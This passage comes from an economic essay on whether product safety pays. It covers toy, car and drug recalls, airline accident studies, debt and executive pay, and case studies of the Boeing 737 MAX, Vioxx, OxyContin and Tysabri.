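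Freedman and colleagues found that after a manufacturer recalled one type of toy, its sales of that type were about 30% lower, relative to its other toys. Most of the recalled toys were no longer on sale by then, so parents were avoiding toys that resembled them. But they didn't avoid the manufacturer's other toys. Mattel, the largest manufacturer, had 12 recalls that year, and its Christmas sales fell by 18%, after an adjustment for sales earlier in the year, while the market as a whole fell by 25%. RC2, a smaller company that sold mostly toy vehicles, did much worse. It recalled 1.7 million pieces of its Thomas the Tank Engine train sets, and its sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%.

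Parents may not have known which company made which toy. Mattel sold many of its toys under the Fisher-Price name, and several companies made Thomas toys under licence. Whatever the reason, a wide range of products seems to have protected Mattel from the penalty. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a wide range can instead increase the penalty. Freedman and colleagues point out that manufacturers have a reason to keep their brands separate, and to publicise a recall under a brand name instead of their own.

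Research on cars has found similar effects. Freedman and colleagues describe two studies from the early 1980s (Crafton, Hoffer and Reilly; Reilly and Hoffer) which found that a recall reduced demand for the recalled model but not for the manufacturer's other cars. But a safety problem with one model can also reduce demand for others that share its name. After reports that the Audi 5000 could accelerate without warning, demand for the Audi 4000 and the Audi Quattro fell as well, according to research that Van Heerde and colleagues cite.

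### Why some losses are small

Some failures barely affect sales. Freedman and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman that found that airline crashes had little or no effect on demand. Crashes may be too rare for passengers to learn much from them about how careful an airline is.

*Can Product Recalls Be Profitable?* (Dong, Xu and Song, 2014) gives more examples. Tesla sold 20% more cars than expected after several of its electric cars caught fire. After Toyota recalled millions of cars in early 2010, the share of Americans who rated its cars as reliable fell from nearly 95% to 72%, but the company went from a loss in 2009 to a profit in 2010. Neither example shows that the failures were harmless, because Tesla was growing fast and had few direct competitors, and Toyota's loss came during a global recession, so its profits would probably have risen anyway.

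In a working paper, Dong and colleagues also studied 84 companies in five industries over six years and found that those that recalled more valuable goods made higher profits, unless the goods came from abroad. They suggest that a recall can lower buyers' expectations, so that buyers are less disappointed with the product they get. A simpler explanation is that a company with a popular product earns more and has more units to recall, and statistical controls may not fully remove that effect. The finding is weak evidence that recalls themselves are profitable.

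Whether customers leave can depend more on how dangerous a failure seems to them than on how many people it hurt. Van Heerde and colleagues mention that sales of Snow Brand milk in Japan fell by 88% after a food-poisoning scandal in 2000. But they also cite a 30% fall at Wendy's restaurants around San Francisco after one woman claimed to have found a finger in her chili. These customers could easily switch to another brand of milk or a nearby restaurant, while businesses that have built their systems around one supplier's software can't leave so quickly.

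News coverage also matters. In the toy study, recalls that produced more than 100 news stories in the following month were associated with about 35% lower sales of that type of toy, while recalls with fewer than ten stories had no measurable effect. The most heavily reported recalls were all Mattel's, so the comparison can't fully separate publicity from other features of those recalls. If the pattern holds more widely, a company will lose few customers over a dangerous product that the press ignores.

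### When careful companies pay for careless ones

In the toy study, Christmas sales were also about 25% lower in 2007 than in 2005 for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Parents seem to have concluded that toys in general were unsafe, which was reasonable, because most manufacturers produced in China and nobody could see the lead. Freedman and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall the recalls caused. A general fall in spending may explain some of it, but probably not all, because book sales held steady that year and video game sales rose by 43%.

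The Volkswagen scandal offers a cleaner comparison because one company was responsible. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates how this affected other German carmakers. It uses a model of what buyers are willing to pay and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in sales between two groups over the same period. It estimates that buyers valued the other German carmakers' cars $2,057 less on average, and that the damage to reputation reduced those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6%.

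An earlier version of the study by Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost American sales of about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2bn. It attributed most of the loss to damage to the reputation of German cars, and some to a shift away from diesel. Some buyers who avoided Volkswagen chose another German car, which offset part of the loss.

The extra pollution mainly harmed people who breathed the exhaust, whereas the lead and the salmonella threatened the buyers' own families. Car buyers may have reacted because they cared about bystanders. They may also have reasoned that a carmaker willing to cheat on pollution might cheat on something that affected them, or worried about the car's resale value. The fall in other German brands' sales doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

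When one company has a safety failure, a competitor gains customers if more people switch to it than leave it. Suppose ten companies have 100,000 customers each, and one loses half of its customers after a serious accident. Of those 50,000 people, 30,000 move to the other nine companies, about 3,300 to each, and the rest stop buying the product. If the accident also scares away 2% of each competitor's own customers, each competitor still gains about 1,300 overall. If it scares away 5%, each loses about 1,700. At 10%, the nine competitors together lose 60,000 customers, more than the 50,000 lost by the company that had the accident.

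In that last case, the careless company bears less than half of the industry's loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident, even counting only the industry's losses. The other nine would benefit from paying for inspections or agreeing on a common safety standard. But each would prefer the others to pay, and the company most likely to cause an accident may refuse to join. A law that binds every company solves this problem, though careful companies also have to pay to comply. After the toy recalls, the United States cut the amount of lead allowed in surface paint from 600 parts per million to 90 for all manufacturers. After the Tylenol deaths, it required tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription.

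Competitors are more likely to gain when the failed company was large and they can show that they don't share its problem. During the peanut butter recall, Kraft withdrew products that made up 70% of the market, and Sanitarium advertised that it roasted its own peanuts. Sanitarium spent 36 times as much on advertising per week as before, and its sales tripled. After the recall, Eta's advertising also helped Sanitarium, probably because it reassured people that peanut butter was safe again, and some of them chose the brand that had never been contaminated.

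A company in Sanitarium's position has less reason to want stricter rules for everyone. Inspections that prevented another contamination would protect it from a general scare about peanut butter, but would also remove its best chance to take customers from a larger competitor.

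## Do financial pressure and competition make products less safe?

Safety failures can cost a company money, but they can also happen because a company is short of money. If careful companies earn more than careless ones, part of the reason may be that profitable companies have more money to spend on safety.

### Companies that are short of money

Airlines are a good place to look for this effect because a crash is hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Her model had this form:

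expected accidents in a year = number of flights × e^(a + b × last year's profit margin + other factors).

A negative b means that more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. The other factors include average flight length, the share of flights abroad, and the year, which is included because flying became much safer over the period. Rose used the previous year's margin so that the low profit couldn't be a result of the crash's cost.

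Her estimate of b was −0.97, which means that an airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate's 95% margin of error just includes zero. But the estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so the pattern isn't simply due to some airlines having better managers, who both make money and avoid accidents. A change within an airline, such as a badly run expansion, could still have hurt both profits and safety.

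The effect seems to come mostly from small airlines. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents at small airlines, but Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. Accidents are too rare to establish this difference, so she also studied reports of less serious hazards from 1981 to 1986. One extra point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. However, airlines may not report every hazard. International flights had almost no reported incidents, probably in part because incidents on those flights went unreported. Rose suggests that margins may matter less at large airlines because they can raise money more easily or because the regulator watches them more closely.

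A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates her result. In it, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The risk may therefore be greatest when an airline is close to its target and a small saving could be enough to reach it. Similarly, Caskey and Ozel found in 2017 that workplace injuries were more common at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts.

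A company that is short of cash may cut safety spending that would pay for itself. In the earlier worked example, a company that bore 30% of the harm did best by spending $11m on safety. Now suppose each dollar it spends costs it $1.50, because it has to borrow at a high rate or give up another profitable project. Its best level of spending falls to $7m, and the chance of an accident rises from 3.3% to 5%. If each dollar costs $3, the company does best by spending nothing.

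*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tested whether financial pressure increases injuries to workers, by matching government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its workplace injury rate was higher the following year by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the increase was 6.5%. Injuries had no relation to debt in later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

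Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to its safety. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, credit became scarce just as some companies had large debts to repay. When the price of oil rose, oil producers had more to spend at their other businesses. Cohn and Wardlaw compared changes in injuries at affected workplaces with those at similar unaffected workplaces. They estimate that a typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%.

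No single test is decisive. The oil comparison covers only 19 producers, and injuries at the affected workplaces might have fallen anyway. But the three events hit mostly different companies, so the same bias is unlikely to appear in all three tests. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. The cuts may therefore have hurt shareholders as well as workers, although bad management could also explain both the low values and the high injury rates.

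Pressure from lenders may also make workplaces less safe. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, its creditors gain power over how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs made work more dangerous for ordinary employees. Companies that break loan conditions are often already in financial trouble, so it's hard to separate the effect of the creditors from the effect of that trouble.

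Not all studies link debt to worse safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though its sample was small and it counted violations rather than injuries. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates improved after private equity firms bought companies, even though such purchases usually add debt. They attribute this to private owners putting less pressure on managers to produce short-term results. Pressure for quick returns may therefore affect safety as much as debt does.

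Workers can sometimes see the danger they face and ask for higher pay, which customers can't do. The closest evidence for products is *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017), which found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis were also more likely to recall a product. As in the workplace study, the timing of the crisis helps separate the effect of debt from the habits of companies that tend to borrow.

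An early draft, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), gives some idea of how much debt affects recalls. It compared companies behind 816 recalls between 2006 and 2010 with others in the same industries. Debt averaged 27% of assets at the recalling companies and 16% at the others, but the recalling companies were also typically dozens of times larger. After allowing for size and other differences, extra debt equal to 10% of assets raised the chance of a recall by only about 0.16 percentage points. Recalls may understate the effect on safety, because a company without cash may put off a recall, as some carmakers have done for other reasons.

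### Companies with more orders than they can fill

High demand can make a company less safe even when it has plenty of cash. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022), Charles, Johnson and colleagues studied how safety at American metal mines changed with world metal prices, which no single mine could control. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. Stopping work for repairs or training costs a mine more when the metal it could have dug is worth more. But when a change in prices gave a mine more cash without making its own output more valuable, injuries fell.

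So extra money makes a company safer if nothing else changes. But a boom also makes each day of delay more expensive, and at these mines that usually affected safety more than the extra money did. The same could be true of a company racing to launch a product, even if investors will give it all the money it wants.

Car factories show a similar pattern. According to *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, building a car in a plant running above 100% of capacity was associated with more than eight additional recalls, costing $167m. Adding four options to a car was associated with two more recalls, costing $46.2m. But busy plants often make popular models, and having more cars on the road gives owners and regulators more chances to discover a defect, which could explain part of the difference.

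Deadlines can affect the regulator too. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on new drugs by set dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, and that drugs approved in those months were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The estimate was very imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues also counted severe warnings and safety alerts, and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

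The deadline may not have caused the problems. Reviewers may have spent the most time on drugs whose safety was in doubt, so more of those drugs would have had problems even without a deadline. The 2012 study offers some evidence against this explanation, since records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the late stages of discussion.

### What chief executives are paid for

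A manager's pay can make a risky shortcut attractive even if it's bad for shareholders. A stock option, for example, gives a manager the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The manager gains if the share price rises above that level but can let the option lapse if it falls below.

Suppose a chief executive has options to buy a million shares at today's price of $50. Rushing out a product is equally likely to raise the share price to $60 or, if the product turns out to be dangerous, cut it to $35. Shareholders would lose an average of $2.50 per share, but the chief executive would gain an average of $5m, because the options would pay $10m if the price rose and lose them nothing if it fell. If they owned a million shares instead, they would lose an average of $2.5m. In this example, options encourage the manager to take risks for the same reason that limited assets encourage a judgment-proof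 company to do so, which is that someone else bears the worst losses.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak tested whether paying chief executives in stock options was linked to product recalls at companies regulated by the FDA. Their sample covered 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, according to the University of Notre Dame's summary, *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015). They compared the share of pay that came as options over two years with recalls in the following year. The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, and the study counted only the FDA's two more serious classes of recall, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. Companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls.

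The link between options and recalls was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer and almost absent for founders, perhaps because founders care about the company for reasons other than money. This fits the theory, but boards don't grant options at random. A board that wants fast growth may choose a bold chief executive, pay them in options and approve a rushed launch. In that case, the recall would have happened under any pay scheme.

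The 2013 draft by Kini and colleagues, which covered more industries, also weakens the case against options. Options are supposed to let chief executives gain from a more volatile share price, but the draft generally found no significant link between the size of that gain and recalls. Recalls were more common where the chief executive earned much more than the executives just below, which may encourage those executives to take risks to win promotion. Recalls were less common where large long-term investors held more of the shares.

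Options also fell from about half of chief executives' pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15% to 20% by 2015, according to Gilroy. Companies had largely replaced them with shares that executives must hold for several years, which lose value if a risk goes wrong.

### Do rivals make a company more careful?

Competition could make products more or less safe. Customers with alternatives can punish a careless company by leaving. But competition also reduces the premium that gives a company a reason to protect its reputation, and it makes delay more expensive, because a rival, such as another AI developer, can take the sales in the meantime.

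In the 2013 draft, Kini and colleagues found more recalls at companies with larger market shares and in industries with fewer competitors. They argue that such companies have less to fear from unhappy customers, and cite similar findings about service at airlines and supermarkets. The evidence on recalls is weaker than it looks because companies that sell more have more to recall, and the draft controlled only for stock-market value, a rough guide to sales. Customers also notice a late flight or an empty shelf immediately, but may never learn about a badly made part.

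Competition can't do much for safety if customers can't compare it. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. Because of market failures, mainstream airlines differ very little in safety, although in theory they would make more money by offering different levels of it to different customers.

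The United States let airlines compete freely on fares and routes from 1978, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. The government continued to regulate safety, so price competition doesn't necessarily make a product more dangerous if every company has to meet the same safety standard. Competition could still make flying less safe indirectly, by pushing weaker airlines into losses.

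Even a reliable count of drug recalls would be hard to interpret. Astvansh and colleagues list competition among the possible causes of recalls, citing research on American drug manufacturers by Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018). That research covers managers' discretion as well as competition, and the two are hard to separate because companies start nearly all drug recalls themselves. If competition made managers both less careful and slower to admit mistakes, the number of recalls could stay the same while the drugs got worse.

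### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer than updating the 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. The following month, Boeing launched the 737 MAX, which put new engines on a design from the 1960s.

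Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the new model without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if its pilots needed that training, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the House of Representatives. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor failed. The pilots' manual didn't explain the software. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

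The aircraft entered service in 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor triggered the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and US airlines couldn't fly it for 20 months. When it returned, the software compared two sensors and pilots had to train in a simulator.

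In January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at $18.6bn. This included $8.3bn to compensate airlines, and most of the rest came from disrupted production. The settlement with the Justice Department a year later added $0.7bn in fines and payments to the victims' families.

Avoiding simulator training may have made financial sense when Boeing made the decision, despite the eventual loss of about $20bn. Boeing had roughly 5,000 orders for the aircraft by the end of 2018. If the training would have cost Boeing $1m per aircraft, a generous assumption, avoiding it saved about $5bn. That saving would exceed the expected loss if the chance of disaster was below 25%.

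Relying on one sensor is much harder to defend. If designing the software around two sensors from the start had cost $200m, an invented but probably high figure, the work would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of a $20bn loss by one percentage point. It seems very likely that managers misjudged the odds, since even a selfish company should have paid for the two-sensor design. They had far less excuse after the first crash, because the danger was no longer hypothetical.

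Lack of money doesn't explain the decision, since Boeing spent more than $40bn buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Its position looks more like that of the mines when prices were high, because a delay would have lost it sales to Airbus.

The Boeing case doesn't show that cutting safety is unprofitable in general, since similar shortcuts that never caused a crash produced no losses to study. Most of the cost came from the grounding imposed by regulators. Without it, Boeing might have lost far less, because Airbus had sold its production years ahead and airlines had few other suppliers.

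The losses may also have made later failures more likely. Boeing's debt rose from about $14bn at the end of 2018 to $64bn at the end of 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The studies of debt and recalls suggest that a company with this much debt would make more mistakes, but one company's history can't show whether debt led to the missing bolts.

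## What has safety earned and cost drug companies?

A patient can't tell a safe drug from a dangerous one by looking at it, and often not even after taking it. Someone who has a heart attack while on a painkiller can't know whether the pill caused it. Few people would pay much for a new medicine if nobody had checked it, so drug companies have more to gain from a strict regulator than most manufacturers do.

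### How approval creates trust

In the United States, a company must normally test a new drug in three stages before selling it. It first gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. It then tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and finally on several hundred to several thousand, comparing them with patients who take a placebo or an older treatment. FDA staff review the results and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what the company may claim on the label.

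This removes much of the problem that Akerlof described, because a doctor can rely on the FDA's review instead of the seller's word. Reputation alone had been a poor guide to whether drugs worked. Until 1962, companies had to show the FDA that a drug was safe but not that it worked. The agency later re-examined drugs it had approved on those terms, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had kept prescribing for years.

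Proof of safety can also win customers directly. Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, mainly promoting it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck tested this in VIGOR, a trial with about 8,000 patients, and the FDA allowed the results onto the label. According to Merck's *2002 Annual Report to Stockholders*, more health insurers then favoured Vioxx over similar drugs, and more than 35 million people had preferred or exclusive access to it through their insurance.

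Trials before approval miss some dangers, however. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one such death. Monitoring therefore continues after launch. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, and companies must pass on the reports they receive to the FDA, which can demand a stronger warning or press the company to withdraw the drug.

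Reports of suspected side effects are much better at revealing that a drug causes an unusual illness than a common one. In a later trial of Vioxx, about 1.5 of every 100 patients a year had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 0.8 on a placebo. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would see less than one extra case a year, probably in someone old enough that a heart attack would not be surprising.

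### What approval costs

Earning this trust delays new drugs and requires expensive research. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries.

The average cost of developing a new drug is hard to estimate. DiMasi and colleagues put it at $2.6bn in 2016, including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. Researchers who used companies' public accounts later got about half that. Even at the lower figure, the cost keeps out competitors who can't afford the trials, which tends to raise prices. But a company that has spent so much, and can charge well above its production costs, also has more to lose from a scandal. That margin is similar to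 the premium that Klein and Leffler thought customers had to pay for quality.

A slow review also harms patients who would have benefited from the drug. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews paid for by company fees had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate suggests that regulators can cut some of the delay without losing most of the protection, though the work on review deadlines gives some reason for caution. A faster review would still miss any danger that takes longer to appear than the drug has been studied.

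### Vioxx

The first strong sign of heart trouble with Vioxx came from VIGOR, the trial that also helped Merck sell the drug. Merck learned the results in March 2000. About 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen was helping or Vioxx was doing harm.

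The FDA added the heart findings to Vioxx's label in April 2002, but the label presented the danger as uncertain. Sales still rose by 8% that year to $2.5bn, according to Merck, although only by about 1% after allowing for changes in wholesalers' stocks.

The APPROVe trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel and also tracked heart attacks and strokes over three years. It found a higher risk with Vioxx than with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it, according to Merck's *2004 Annual Report*.

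Merck's shares fell by 27% that day, which cut the company's value by about $27bn, 37 times the $726m that Merck recorded as the cost of the withdrawal itself. Investors were also pricing in lawsuits and the loss of one of Merck's biggest products. Reuters (2004) reported that the withdrawal had erased $2.5bn in annual sales and would reduce 2004 profit by 50 to 55 cents a share. Merck still earned $2.61 a share that year.

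Merck and its critics disagree about how the company acted in the four years between the two trials. Merck says it acted on the science available at the time. It points out that APPROVe showed no extra risk in the first 18 months of treatment, and that it withdrew the drug voluntarily. In February 2005, the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that the balance of benefits and risks supported selling Vioxx, but Merck never brought it back.

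Legal Examiner, a partisan site for plaintiffs' lawyers, accuses Merck of using faulty data to quiet doctors' concerns from 2000 onwards, but medical researchers made related criticisms. In 2004, Jüni and colleagues pooled the existing trials and concluded in *The Lancet* that the evidence of harm had been strong enough by the end of 2000. In 2005, the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticised the published VIGOR article for leaving out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. In 2006, Merck corrected an error in the statistics behind the 18-month claim.

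The government's case doesn't settle the dispute. In 2011, Merck agreed to pay $950m and plead guilty to a misdemeanour (Justice Department, *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*). But the plea concerned Merck's promotion of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use (Journal Watch, *Merck Pleads Guilty and Pays $950 Million for Illegal Promotion of Vioxx*, 2011). Statements about heart safety came up only in the civil settlement, where Merck's general counsel said the company had acted "responsibly and in good faith" (Pharmaceutical Processing World, *Merck & Co. to pay $950M to settle Vioxx probe*).

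Merck had ambiguous data and a $2.5bn incentive to prefer the interpretation that its drug was harmless, so I think elaborate fraud was probably unnecessary.

### Did Vioxx make a profit?

In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85bn to settle American claims that Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes. It faced about 26,600 lawsuits covering 47,000 groups of plaintiffs, according to Merck (2007), but it had won 12 of the 17 jury verdicts and admitted no fault. Claimants had to prove their injury, show that they had received at least 30 pills, and have received enough pills to suggest that they took Vioxx in the 14 days before the injury.

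Merck didn't publish the profit on Vioxx alone, so I estimate the drug's sales to compare with these losses. The Pharma Letter's *Five key products push Merck & Co sales up 23%* gives Vioxx sales of $2.20bn for 2000, but Merck's later accounts, which subtract rebates, show only $2.1bn for all its painkillers that year, so I use the lower figure. For 2004, I subtract sales of a newer drug, Arcoxia, from Merck's painkiller sales, which leaves about $1.5bn. Vioxx sales from 2000 to 2004 total about $11bn, and sales in 1999, the launch year, would add a little.

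The table uses the 2002 margin of Merck's drug business, which kept about 55% of its sales after paying for production, marketing and administration. This margin excludes research costs because Merck had already paid most of them before the launch.

| Item | Amount | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on sales, 2000–2004 | $6.0bn | $11bn of sales at a 55% margin |
| Settlement of injury claims | −$4.85bn | Merck |
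| Legal defence | −$1.9bn | Reserves up to 2007, from Merck |
| Federal and state penalties and civil claims | −$0.95bn | Justice Department |
| Cost of the withdrawal | −$0.23bn | Merck, without refunds, which the sales figure already subtracts |
| Canadian claims | −$0.03bn | Middle of the range agreed by Merck |
| **Result** | **−$1.9bn** | |

On these assumptions, Merck would have been better off financially if it had never sold Vioxx, but the result depends heavily on the profit margin used. At 45%, which also subtracts a share of research costs, the loss grows to about $3bn. At 82%, which subtracts only production costs, Vioxx made a profit of about $1bn. Both earnings and legal costs are counted before tax, which is roughly fair because Merck expected to deduct most of the settlement. The figures exclude the $830m that Merck agreed to pay shareholders in 2016, since that mostly moved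 money from one group of investors to another.

The result also depends on how many victims claimed. Pink Sheet's *Merck's Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation* reports that the settlement covered 45,000 to 50,000 claims, out of more than 90,000 potential claimants. So roughly 53% claimed, and settlement and defence together cost Merck about $142,000 per claim. The next table keeps that cost per claim and changes only the share who claim. Its last column also values every payment as of 2002, the middle of the sales period, using an interest rate of 8%.

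| Share who claim | Claims | Merck's gain or loss | Gain or loss in 2002 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | +$3.5bn | +$4.5bn |
| 25% | 22,500 | +$1.6bn | +$3.3bn |
| 53% (actual) | 47,500 | −$1.9bn | +$0.9bn |
| 100% | 90,000 | −$8.0bn | −$3.1bn |

Merck had the use of its Vioxx sales revenue for about six years before it started paying victims. Without counting interest on that revenue, Merck breaks even on the drug if 38% of potential claimants file claims. With interest, it breaks even at about 64%. The actual claim rate was between the two, so the interest from the delay is enough to turn a loss into a profit.

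The share could well have been lower. Patients in 42 states had three years or less to sue, and some who sued had lost their pharmacy records. In April 2009, the administrators stopped granting extra time to find missing records, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The pool of victims may also have been larger. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If the top of that range is right, only about a third of the victims claimed.

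Merck probably did not pay for most of the harm. If each of 90,000 cases did $1m of harm, a modest figure given that many victims died, the total was $90bn. Merck's $8bn bill was about 9% of that. In the worked example at the start, a company that bears so little of the harm spends nothing on safety.

An early warning might have been more profitable for Merck as well as safer. Much of the $27bn that Merck lost in value was profit that investors had expected from a drug they thought was safe. Honesty in 2000 could not have preserved all of that, but it might have preserved some. Pfizer's Celebrex, a similar drug, stayed on the market with a prominent warning. Its sales fell from about $3.3bn in 2004 to $1.7bn in 2005, then recovered to nearly $3bn a year. Celebrex may simply be safer than Merck's drug, but if an early warning had let Merck keep even $1bn of annual sales for ten years, that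 would have been worth $5.5bn at the same margin.

### OxyContin and the money that left early

Merck could pay its $8bn bill, which was less than a year and a half of net income at its 2004 rate of $5.8bn a year. Purdue Pharma, a private company owned by members of the Sackler family, could not afford its own. It launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The FDA had let it state on the label that the pill's slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, although no trial had shown this. Purdue's sales staff could then use the FDA's credibility to sell a dangerous drug.

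In 2007, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, and the company paid about $600m. The marketing continued, and from 2007 to 2017 Purdue sold to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to believe were supplying the drugs without a legitimate medical purpose, according to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. It also paid kickbacks to doctors.

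Over roughly the same decade, the Sacklers took about $11bn out of Purdue, around three quarters of its assets, according to the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion in the case. About $4.6bn of that went to taxes. Shavell's judgment-proof company happens to have too few assets to pay for the harm it does, whereas the Sacklers reduced Purdue's assets themselves, years before the lawsuits that would claim them. Courts can recover some payments of this kind, but usually only those made within the last few years.

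Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. Under a first plan, the family would have paid $4.3bn over nine years in return for lifelong protection from lawsuits, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). A higher court rejected that plan, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court can't impose such protection on people who don't agree to it. The family and the states then negotiated a $7.4bn settlement.

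On April 28, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Purdue to a $3.5bn fine and $2bn in forfeiture, the last step before the settlement of thousands of lawsuits could take effect (Mulvihill, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, 2026). The Justice Department was due to collect only $225m of the $5.5bn total (KTVU, *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal*, 2026). Purdue closed on May 1. Its successor, Knoa Pharma, belongs to a non-profit foundation and still makes opioids, but may not advertise them (New York Attorney General, *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*).

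The Sacklers paid $1.5bn that day and owe $500m in May 2027, another $500m in May 2028, and more after that. Connecticut expected its first payment in the autumn of 2026, seven years after it sued. Individual victims will share $865m, or about 12% of the total, and many have struggled with the paperwork, according to Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity*.

The family may still come out ahead. It withdrew about $6.4bn after tax, with an average withdrawal date of around 2012. At a return of 5% a year, that would have grown to about $12.7bn by 2026. Its share of the settlement is about $6.5bn, and less in present value because it pays over 15 years. The return on the family's investments isn't public, so this is only an illustration, but the withdrawals would have been a bad financial decision only if that return was very poor.

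### A withdrawal that saved the drug

Biogen Idec and Elan had much less time to profit from a dangerous drug. The FDA approved Tysabri, their multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. Three months later, the companies learned of one confirmed and one suspected case of PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection, among trial patients. They suspended sales almost immediately. Biogen Idec's shares fell by more than 40% in a day and Elan's by about 70%.

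The companies then re-examined patients from the trials to estimate the risk. In 2006, the FDA let Tysabri return under a programme that registers and monitors every American patient who takes it. By 2009, annual sales exceeded $1bn. The early withdrawal looked disastrous to investors on the day, but it preserved a product that doctors would still prescribe.

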